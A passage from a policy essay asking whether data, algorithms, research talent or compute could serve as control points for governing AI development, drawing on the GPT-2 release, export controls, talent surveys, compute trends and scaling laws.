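Material accountancy could not help, because it relies on stolen plutonium being missing from the plant. If a thief copies a dataset, the original remains, so the closing stock still matches the books and the "material unaccounted for" is zero. The copy would also be hard to detect because it can be physically tiny. The text used to train GPT-2, a prominent language model of 2019, came to about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. An inspector could measure a dataset's size, but size is a poor guide to how useful the data is, so it would be hard to set anything like a significant quantity.

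### Data from self-play

Data might still have been worth guarding if developers had no other way to get it. In 2017 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind showed that they had another way for at least one difficult task, playing Go. Its program AlphaGo had learned partly from millions of moves by human experts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that was given only the rules.

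AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves against itself. In each position it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which were promising, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days and about 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion.

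David Silver, who led the project, said that people tended to assume machine learning was about big data and massive computation, but that "algorithms matter much more." Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, which relayed the remark, notes that the new program used 4 processors where the old one had used 48. Those figures are for playing a match. Producing the training games took far more hardware, as a rough estimate shows. The program spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, so if a game lasted 200 moves, the games took

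4.9 × 10⁶ × 200 × 0.4 ≈ 3.9 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than 12 years on one machine playing one game at a time. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 such machines. AlphaGo Zero needed no human data, but it got its data by spending computation.

Self-play works unusually easily for Go because the rules are exact and a computer can determine who won. Engineers can also simulate traffic, including rare accidents that no real car has recorded, but a model trained this way may learn the simulator's mistakes. No simulator reproduces a patient or a battlefield as faithfully as a computer reproduces a Go board. Self-play therefore weakened the case for data as a control point, but it did not make real data unnecessary.

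Lee recognized that training AI with less data would threaten his own argument. He said at Asia House in London that finding out how to do it would be a huge breakthrough, but would "neutralise China's advantage."

### Why open publication made denial hard

Algorithms are as necessary as data, and good ones have no obvious substitute. But by the late 2010s researchers had published nearly all of the important ones. An authority trying to restrict them would have had to recall papers that people around the world had already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

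They also rate the inputs to AI on how easily outsiders can detect them and how easily owners can exclude others from them. Data and algorithms both rate low on detection. On exclusion, data rates medium and algorithms rate low. These ratings are judgments by people arguing for controls on compute, not measurements, but the low exclusion rating for algorithms is hard to dispute because AI researchers published so freely at the time.

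An authority might still have hoped to hold back new work. In 2019 OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, tried this with GPT-2.

### GPT-2 as an experiment in withholding

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. In February 2019 OpenAI described the model in a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million adjustable numbers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. It studied the risks during those nine months and hoped that other researchers and the public would use the time to prepare.

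Many AI researchers were annoyed. On Reddit, one asked whether to keep an MNIST model secret for fear of malicious use. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that beginners practice on.

OpenAI had explained the method in its paper and mainly held back the weights of the larger models. The episode is therefore a test of how long a model stays scarce when others know roughly how to make it. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet published a full-size copy.

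Two master's students at Brown University did so that same month. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reports that the pair had never worked on language modeling. They adapted the code of a similar model called Grover and rebuilt the training text by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Google provided the cloud computing, worth about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

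Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was not a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results. They also found little evidence of misuse, but admitted that they could not easily observe governments or skilled criminals. It is therefore hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI finished the process partly to give the field what its *GPT-2 1.5B release* calls a "test case."

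The replication was quick partly because it was cheap. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger than the replicated model. Sastry and colleagues note that the first groups to replicate GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had large grants from those who did.

Staged release remained a way to gain time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend it, but that it can fail quickly. In 2022, the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first let people use a hosted version.

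### Flynn's case against software controls

Meanwhile, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the US Department of Commerce to set export controls on emerging technologies, and that November the department asked for advice on which ones to cover. CSET (2019) responded in January with a letter about AI. A year later, Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compared possible targets for controls, from software and datasets to chips and the machines that make them.

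Flynn distinguished general-purpose AI software, including toolkits such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, from software for a particular application. He compared the general-purpose kind to a "machinist shop," where people make specialized tools. He argued that controls on it would fail, partly because the companies that wrote it wanted everyone to have it. Firms that sell expensive software often fail to stop piracy even though they have a reason to fight it, and Google had no such reason because it was giving TensorFlow away.

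Flynn also thought the attempt would hurt the United States. American law can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country, so a broad rule could have kept many Silicon Valley researchers from their work. Other countries would have kept sharing code online. Researchers had protested even when a laboratory withheld its own model, GPT-2, which suggested to Flynn that they would strongly oppose such a rule.

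Application-specific software was a better target for controls. Its makers earned money by selling it, so they already tried to limit copying, and existing rules covered the militarily sensitive cases. The same was true of trained models and military datasets.

Flynn preferred to control the equipment for making advanced chips. A few firms in democratic countries produced nearly all of it, and the machines were large, rare and extremely hard to copy. The Dutch company ASML sold a few dozen of its most advanced lithography machines a year at about $116 million each. A government can define such a machine in a regulation and find out where it went. Flynn advised against broad new controls on chips until stricter controls on the equipment were in place, because he expected China to respond by building its own chip industry.

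Flynn wanted to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, so his paper does not show that equipment controls could limit AI development everywhere. His assumption that each trained system could serve only a single, narrow purpose also became outdated within months. GPT-3 could translate, summarize and write code, and OpenAI sold access to it without releasing the weights. It was as general as the machinist shop, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to guard it. This weakens Flynn's claim that general AI software would always spread, though not his argument about published toolkits.

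### The geospatial imagery rule

A month before Flynn's paper, the Commerce Department had restricted exports of one kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a license to export certain programs for analyzing satellite and aerial images to any country except Canada. American companies had not previously needed a special license to sell satellite imagery software abroad, according to Chad Bown (2020) of the Peterson Institute for International Economics.

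The rule was very narrow. It applied only to software for training a deep convolutional neural network, the same type of model as AlexNet, and only if the program did four things: let users mark objects through a graphical interface; even out differences in scale, color and rotation; train the network on the results; and find similar objects by matching their rotational patterns. A program that lacked only the graphical interface would have fallen outside the rule. Anyone could still use the underlying method.

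The control was also temporary. It would last one year, and the bureau could extend it twice if the government asked its partners to adopt the same restriction. The United States proposed the restriction to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which dual-use goods to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The bureau therefore extended the control until January 6, 2023.

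In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of such items, still listed that end date, which suggests that the control lapsed. The pandemic caused much of the delay, so the lapse is weak evidence that software controls cannot work. The drafting is more revealing because, to avoid restricting a whole field, officials had to describe one product so exactly that a competitor could easily build something slightly different.

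### Synthetic data and secret methods

Since then, it has become even harder to restrict access to data. Developers now train models on large amounts of synthetic, or computer-generated, data. In mathematics and programming, the process resembles AlphaGo Zero's. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers can also train on the answers of someone else's model, so any model the public can use is a possible source of data.

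Military data is a partial exception. Vasankari's doctoral dissertation, *War Machine Learning* (University of Turku, 2026), argues that the data ecosystem is the main constraint on military AI. Goldman and Grossman's *From Data to Victory* (2026) argues that armed forces gain an advantage from being able to collect and process data, build models from it and use them. Both support the view that preparing data for a specific purpose matters more than having a lot of it. But armed forces already keep much of this data secret for their own reasons, and this secrecy doesn't limit what they build with it themselves.

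By contrast, leading laboratories now keep many of their algorithms secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method. Sastry and colleagues contrasted this with GPT-2 and expected the secrecy to grow. Secrecy has not always delayed competitors for long. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published both the weights and a description of the method.

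Even a well-kept secret would be a poor control point for an outside authority. A laboratory that hides its methods from competitors usually hides them from inspectors too. A government could require disclosure, but it would have trouble telling whether the laboratory had left something out. A laboratory also cannot keep everything it knows secret, because a researcher who moves to a competitor will remember which ideas worked, even without taking any files.

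## Could scarce research talent have been the control point?

A laboratory can't easily protect know-how that leaves with a researcher. But if very few people have that know-how, an authority could still monitor them. Very few seemed to have it around 2017, the year Allen and Chan remarked that basic AI research drew on a very limited pool of people.

Pay was the most visible sign of the shortage. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a New York Times report that specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and top names millions. Google, Facebook and a few other large companies did much of the hiring, often from universities. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) reports that by 2014 about 40% of publications on deep learning, the family of methods that includes AlexNet,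 had an author at a company, up from almost none in 2006. Universities were slow to expand training. Berkeley's doctoral program in electrical engineering and computer science had 341 applications in 2008 and more than 2,500 in 2017, but its entering class grew only from 10 to 38.

If only people like these could build dangerous systems, an authority might have been able to control AI by tracking a few thousand individuals, though it would first have had to decide which ones to track.

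### How many experts were there?

Several companies tried to count AI experts in 2017 and 2018. Element AI, a Montreal startup that built AI systems for other firms, produced the most widely quoted figures. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018) compares them with an estimate by Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Celia Chen in the South China Morning Post and Xconomy's *Amid Global Race for A.I. Talent, China's Tencent Sets Up Seattle Lab* also covered Tencent's estimate. Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company, then searched the web for people with machine learning skills. In Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*, its chief executive said it had found "much more" talent.

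| Count | Figure | People included | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, 2017 | under 1,000 | People able to steer the direction of AI research | Chen |
| Element AI, 2018 | about 5,000 | People publishing and presenting at academic conferences | IndustryWeek |
| Element AI, 2017 | under 10,000 | People active at academic AI conferences in the past seven years | IndustryWeek |
| Element AI, 2018 | about 22,000 | People with a PhD since 2015 whose LinkedIn profiles list AI terms and coding skills | IndustryWeek |
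| Element AI, 2018 | at most 90,000 | The same, with a PhD from any year | IndustryWeek |
| Tencent, 2017 | 200,000 to 300,000 | Researchers and industry practitioners, up to a third of them still in training | IndustryWeek, Xconomy |
| Diffbot, 2018 | over 700,000 | People with machine learning skills | Zwetsloot and colleagues |

The largest figure is at least 700 times the smallest, mainly because the companies counted different people. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold point out that there was no accepted definition of an AI expert. The term could mean a scientist able to lead a research team or a junior engineer who could carry out coding tasks. The sources also missed people, since few in China used LinkedIn and counts of conference authors left out industry employees, who had less reason to publish. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold knew of no credible estimate of the size of China's AI workforce.

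Even a single company's figures were hard to compare from year to year. Element AI (2019) counted authors at 21 conferences, up from three in its previous report. VentureBeat (2019) reports that Element AI counted 22,400 authors in 2018, 19% more than in 2017. With the wider count, the 2017 figure was therefore about 18,800, nearly four times the 5,000 in the previous report. Element AI also had a commercial reason to make experts look rare, since customers who could hire their own teams would need its services less. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said the aim was to persuade governments and universities to train more people.

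Plutonium can be measured in kilograms, and nuclear inspectors worry about a 1% error. Researchers are not interchangeable, and nobody could say how many would make up a significant quantity, but AlexNet, which had three authors, suggests the number could be small.

Later counts have sorted people more carefully. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) divides more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals into three tiers, from people familiar with AI to the researchers and engineers who develop it. However, it leaves out China's domestic workforce because the data are too poor. An authority trying to apply the same limits to every major developer would need to count that workforce too.

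### Attracting and keeping researchers

Talent could serve as a control point in three ways. Governments could attract and keep researchers, they could restrict researchers' movements or employment, or researchers could withhold their own labor. Most of the early evidence was about attracting and keeping researchers, because American policymakers wanted to know whether the United States would keep its lead.

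Zwetsloot, who had compiled the Yale reading list on AI arms control, led much of this work at CSET. CSET researchers collected career data on 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities and analyzed 43,000 immigration records for *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019). About 90% of the international PhD students took a job in the United States after graduating, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The rate exceeded 90% for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and was about 75% for Europeans.

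American universities were awarding about 3,000 PhDs a year to international students in AI-related fields. If the same rates applied to all of them, fewer than 600 from each year's class would leave within five years. Since less than a fifth of those who left went to China, fewer than 120 would go there.

These graduates had already chosen to study in the United States. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn, Horowitz, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) also covered researchers living elsewhere. In the autumn of 2019 it surveyed people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of the 3,030 contacted completed the survey. Of those living outside the United States, 58% put their chance of moving there within three years above 25%, compared with 35% for Britain and 28% for Canada among people living outside those countries. When asked what mattered in such a decision, 91% of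 respondents chose professional opportunities.

Few of the researchers surveyed said they would consider moving to China, but 53% of those with a Chinese undergraduate degree did. Only 21 respondents lived in China, so the survey is a weak guide to what researchers there wanted. It also measured intentions, which people can change more easily than their jobs.

In 2020, MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, introduced the Global AI Talent Tracker, a dataset by Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee of where top researchers had studied and where they worked (Paulson Institute, 2020). *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covered the same people five years later. The tracker had sampled 675 authors of papers accepted at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference that takes about one submission in five, and used each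 author's undergraduate country as a rough stand-in for country of origin. About 29% of the authors had come from China and 20% from the United States, but 59% worked at American institutions and only 11% at Chinese ones.

MacroPolo repeated the exercise with authors from the 2022 conference. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that 47% of these authors came from China and 18% from the United States. The share working at American institutions had fallen to 42%, while the share at Chinese institutions had risen to 28%. NeurIPS accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022 as in 2019, so the number of researchers at American institutions could have grown even as their share fell.

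ITIF called the contest for talent largely zero-sum because each Chinese researcher who moves to the United States is one fewer for China. That is true of each individual move, but the total number of researchers grew quickly. Attracting researchers can help one country get ahead of another, but it does not limit how many people worldwide can build a powerful system.

Retention is also a weak form of denial, even when it works well. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions at the time. In 2025, 87 were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. That is good for American employers, but a plutonium store that lost a tenth of its contents to a rival in six years would not be secure.

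One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who had earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has since raised more than $1 billion and released the Kimi models, which are among the best with public weights. Yang had the help of many colleagues trained in China, so the case does not prove that one person's move was decisive, but it suggests that even a low rate of departure can matter a great deal.

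### Paying weapons scientists to stay

Governments had faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons laboratories lost much of their funding, and Western governments feared that unpaid scientists would sell their skills to states seeking weapons of mass destruction. In 1992 the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in March 1994. A similar center followed in Ukraine.

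NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* describes how the Moscow center developed, approved, financed and monitored projects that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. The center didn't forbid them to emigrate or require them to give up weapons research. Its officials told the National Research Council that they aimed to offer other work, not to stop all weapons work in the former Soviet Union. In *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), the council noted that the grants did not necessarily support the scientists full-time, but found no evidence that the grants had paid for military work.

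Alessi and Lehman judged in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) that the center had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful research, but nobody can know how many would otherwise have sold their skills abroad. The center also could not stop people who stayed from passing on what they knew. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned of "brain drain through training," in which foreign specialists came to post-Soviet institutions to learn. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds.

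The arrangement also depended on the host government. The Moscow Times reported in 2011 that Russia was withdrawing from the program, which had received $1 billion from the United States and other foreign donors and had reached tens of thousands of experts.

AI researchers would have been much harder to recruit into such a program. Many Soviet weapons scientists worked at known state institutes and badly needed an income, so a modest grant could persuade them to take other work. Private employers were competing to hire leading AI researchers. Paying each of the 5,000 people in Element AI's conference count $400,000 a year, the middle of the range in the New York Times report, would have cost $2 billion annually. That is twice what foreign donors gave the Moscow center over about 17 years.

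A nuclear scientist who moved to another country still needed uranium or plutonium, which were also controlled. An AI researcher who moved would need computers and data, but no safeguards agency tracked either in the 1990s and 2000s.

### Restricting where researchers go

A government can also use the law to limit where researchers go. The Soviet Union kept many weapons scientists in closed cities that outsiders could not enter without permission. In a free country, researchers may generally quit, emigrate or talk to colleagues, subject to secrecy and export laws. Courts in California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, will not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

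The United States instead put more pressure on people trying to enter or remain. Sheehan and Zhuang write that from 2018 the government imposed or considered restrictions on student visas, including a complete ban on Chinese students. Long delays left researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors charged Chinese researchers in several well-publicized cases, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the government.

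Such measures may protect particular secrets, but they can also drive away people the government wants to keep, and a researcher refused a visa can still do research elsewhere. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold recommended targeted action against harmful transfers of know-how but warned that broad restrictions would worsen the American talent shortage. Later, in October 2022, the United States restricted the help that Americans could give to some Chinese chip factories.

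China has since tried to keep some of its experts at home. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travelers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. The Information reported soon after that DeepSeek was restricting some employees' travel. These limits may slow the flow of know-how out of China, but they do not reduce the research done there.

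### When researchers refuse

Researchers might also exercise control by refusing to build certain systems. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in 2019 that the best thing they could do was "vote with their feet." He thought each researcher had a lot of power because there were not enough of them to go around. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community*, which covers campaigns from 2013 to 2019, starts from this remark.

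The best-known case is Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google's role became public in March 2018, and the next month 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

In a smaller campaign that April, fifty researchers said they would boycott all work with KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research center with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They feared the university would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon stated that it would not.

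Belfield gives two reasons for these successes. First, AI researchers formed an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs and recognized expertise that policymakers need. They attended the same conferences, knew one another and could speak to senior officials. Second, they were employees who were hard to replace, so an employer that ignored them risked losing work it could not easily get done elsewhere. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall.

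Their position had weaknesses too. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and nondisclosure agreements kept many from speaking publicly, even after they had left. Employees also could not object to projects they did not know about. In August 2018, Google employees learned that the company had been secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two anonymous employees wrote that it was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" to rely on individual staff to catch each new project.

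Agreement among researchers was also limited. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) is a survey that takes its title from two AI professionals' answers about working for the Pentagon. The first phrase was one respondent's most convincing reason to do such work, and the second was another's reason not to.

Project Maven shows that researchers could change what a company did, which is more than anyone had achieved by trying to restrict datasets or published algorithms. But the Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise in its AI principles not to develop weapons. Refusal could limit a technology, rather than one employer's part in it, only if nearly everyone able to do the work refused, including people in countries where employees cannot safely protest.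 An outside authority also cannot direct the power to withhold labor, because it belongs to the researchers.

### Why the shortage could not last

Belfield expected the supply of researchers to grow and thought this would weaken their bargaining power unless demand grew faster. The same growth would make talent a worse control point. A stock of plutonium grows only when somebody produces more, while a researcher can teach a class of students who can each later teach others. Free online courses also let people start learning without entering a university.

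The number of AI specialists was rising quickly by 2019. Element AI's count of people who identified themselves online as AI specialists grew from 22,064 to 36,524 in about a year, although some of the increase may reflect updated profiles. The 19% annual growth in conference authors is probably more reliable. At that rate the number doubles in about four years, roughly the time Belfield gives for a machine learning PhD in Britain.

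Inspectors could not seal researchers as they seal containers of plutonium. A researcher may sit in the same office as last year but be working on something else. A government also cannot store researchers for later use, because a few years away from a fast-moving field can leave their knowledge far out of date.

New people could also learn enough to copy important work before an authority noticed them. A list of known experts from early 2019 would not have included the two master's students who replicated GPT-2. Tacit knowledge probably made harder projects more difficult to copy, but to control it, an authority would have had to track who had learned what from whom, which even the researchers' employers did not fully know.

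### What researchers said was holding them back

CSET surveyed researchers to test a belief that many people held by 2022, that computing power mattered more than talent. It reported in *"The Main Resource Is the Human"* (Musser et al., 2023) that more respondents named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) gives the details of the survey.

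The team identified about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences and had worked at American institutions, along with nearly 3,900 people in industry. Fewer than 2% of them took part. They gave 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, most of them in June 2022. About two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics.

Ninety percent of the researchers surveyed rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the project they thought had contributed most to their field. Fifty-two percent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51% of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of people or data more often than for lack of compute.

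The survey respondents did consider compute important. 59% strongly agreed that it had driven AI progress over the past decade, the highest share for any of the five factors offered. For the next decade, that share fell to 40%, while the share for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%.

Respondents who already used a great deal of compute worried more about getting enough of it. This exception is important because the typical AI researcher is not trying to build the most capable model. Someone studying how a small robot grasps a cup may need a good student more than another thousand chips. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that large, general models depend heavily on compute but say that this affects only a small minority of researchers. In an article for The Hill, Musser (2023) cautioned against designing policy for the whole field around "a few important but anomalous language models."

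This is sound advice for a government deciding how to fund research, but one worried about the most powerful systems is mainly concerned with those few models and can let most researchers carry on as before. The survey also measured which resource people wanted more of, and even the resource that limits researchers most may be one that no authority can withhold.

Talent remained expensive at the frontier. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) estimated that labor made up 29% to 49% of total costs at laboratories training the most advanced models.

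### The hiring contest of 2025 and 2026

Competition for the best-known researchers then became much fiercer. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed that such offers were common, but it hired several senior researchers from OpenAI and other competitors that summer.

Top AI researchers were highly paid, but the wider workforce was large and much cheaper. Interface counted more than 207,000 AI professionals in the Indian city of Bengaluru, more than twice as many as in any American city. The median software professional in the surrounding state of Karnataka earned about $12,000 a year, compared with more than $131,000 in the United States. Most of these people did different work from Meta's new recruits, but the contrast still makes it hard to describe AI talent as one scarce material. Companies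 were bidding for a small group within the talent pool, and the members of that group changed as AI methods changed.

Researchers also became more likely to leave the United States. Interface reports that among American workers who changed jobs, the share who moved to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. For the first time in years, more AI professionals were moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction. Tighter American visa rules may have contributed.

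By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Humans still chose many of the problems and judged many of the results, and they did not always trust the systems to work alone. But a laboratory short of engineers could do some of the engineering by running more copies of a model, if it had enough chips.

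## Why did compute come to look like the decisive input?

Researchers had known since AlexNet that more computing power helped, but few people outside the leading laboratories knew how much of it the biggest projects used. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

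### Counting operations

Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations used to train a single model because they thought this number was most likely to track how powerful the best models were. The speed of one chip or the size of a company's largest data center would have been a worse guide, since developers could not always use thousands of chips together to train one model.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the full analysis behind the headline figures, describes two ways of estimating the total compute used to train a model. If a paper gave enough detail about the model, OpenAI multiplied the operations needed for each training example by the number of examples processed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' actual speed, which it usually assumed was a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the first method gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the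 second about 5.0 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed to be right only within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to establish a 300,000-fold increase.

Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and their employers being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most of the results used between one and eight graphics chips. By 2018, the largest runs used hardware that had cost millions of dollars. This matters for control because far fewer buyers can afford thousands of graphics cards than can afford one faster card.

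The estimate describes only the projects that used the most compute. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and they also listed important ones that had used little. The Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all later language models, took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to demonstrate, about 16 times as much as AlexNet. Inventing the method took little compute compared with what developers later used to build the largest models they could with it.

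Some readers found the trend discouraging. *On AI and Compute* relays an argument by Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel that if recent progress had needed such huge increases in computation, people should expect less from further increases.

### A slower trend

The growth rate depends heavily on which systems one includes. Amodei and Hernandez had used 15, ending with the unusually compute-intensive AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 notable systems going back to 1952 and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months after that.

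Sevilla and his colleagues also thought that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo. At first, these models used at least a hundred times as much training compute as ordinary ones, but their compute grew more slowly. The researchers had picked them out by intuition and had fewer than twenty, so they warned that the slower growth might be noise.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
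|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 12-fold | about 200,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4-fold | about 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2-fold | about 70-fold |

The differences between these rates matter greatly for forecasting the cost of a training run, but less for choosing a control point. Even the slowest rate is well ahead of Moore's law, so developers at the frontier had to keep buying more chips.

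### Scaling laws

A spending trend does not show how much the spending improved performance. Dafoe had asked how performance depends on each input, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) gave part of the answer. The researchers trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and compared the results.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Its adjustable numbers are its parameters. Kaplan and his colleagues found that when the model was the best size for the available compute, and there was enough text, the loss followed a simple formula:

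L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a fitted constant. Similar formulas relate the loss to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095.

Because the exponent is small, reducing the loss takes a lot of compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. But the improvement was regular, and the formula held while compute varied by a factor of about 100 million. The model's shape mattered much less. When Kaplan and his colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

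A company could therefore expect more chips and text to produce a better model without a new idea, and could estimate the improvement before spending the money. This predictability did more than the growth trend to make compute look decisive. Garfinkel was right to worry about diminishing returns, but the returns were predictable enough to attract investment.

A developer could use the formula to forecast a new model's loss fairly well without knowing whether the model would be able to write a working program. The loss also cannot fall to zero, because no one can predict text perfectly, so the curve must flatten eventually. And performance suffers if compute grows while data does not. Compute stood out partly because the text and the methods were already easy to get.

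### How DeepMind revised the laws

Kaplan and his colleagues had advised developers to use extra compute mainly to train bigger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that model size and the amount of training text should instead grow in equal proportion.

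They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model. Developers normally lower it as a run proceeds. Kaplan and his colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, so a model measured partway through still had too high a learning rate, and its loss was worse than if the schedule had been planned for a run of that length. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Kaplan's team had also relied more on very small models.

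One of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods fitted this formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little training. The best use of a fixed amount of compute balances these two terms.

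DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

After the revision, compute still limited model size and training data, but the case for controlling it was more complicated. Developers could train better models on the same chips. They also needed far more text than they had been using, so data regained some of its importance. A model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter of the memory to run, so a thief who copied its weights would need less hardware to use them.

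### The chips behind GPT-3

The amount of compute in a training run is easy to estimate. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six in all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

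6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

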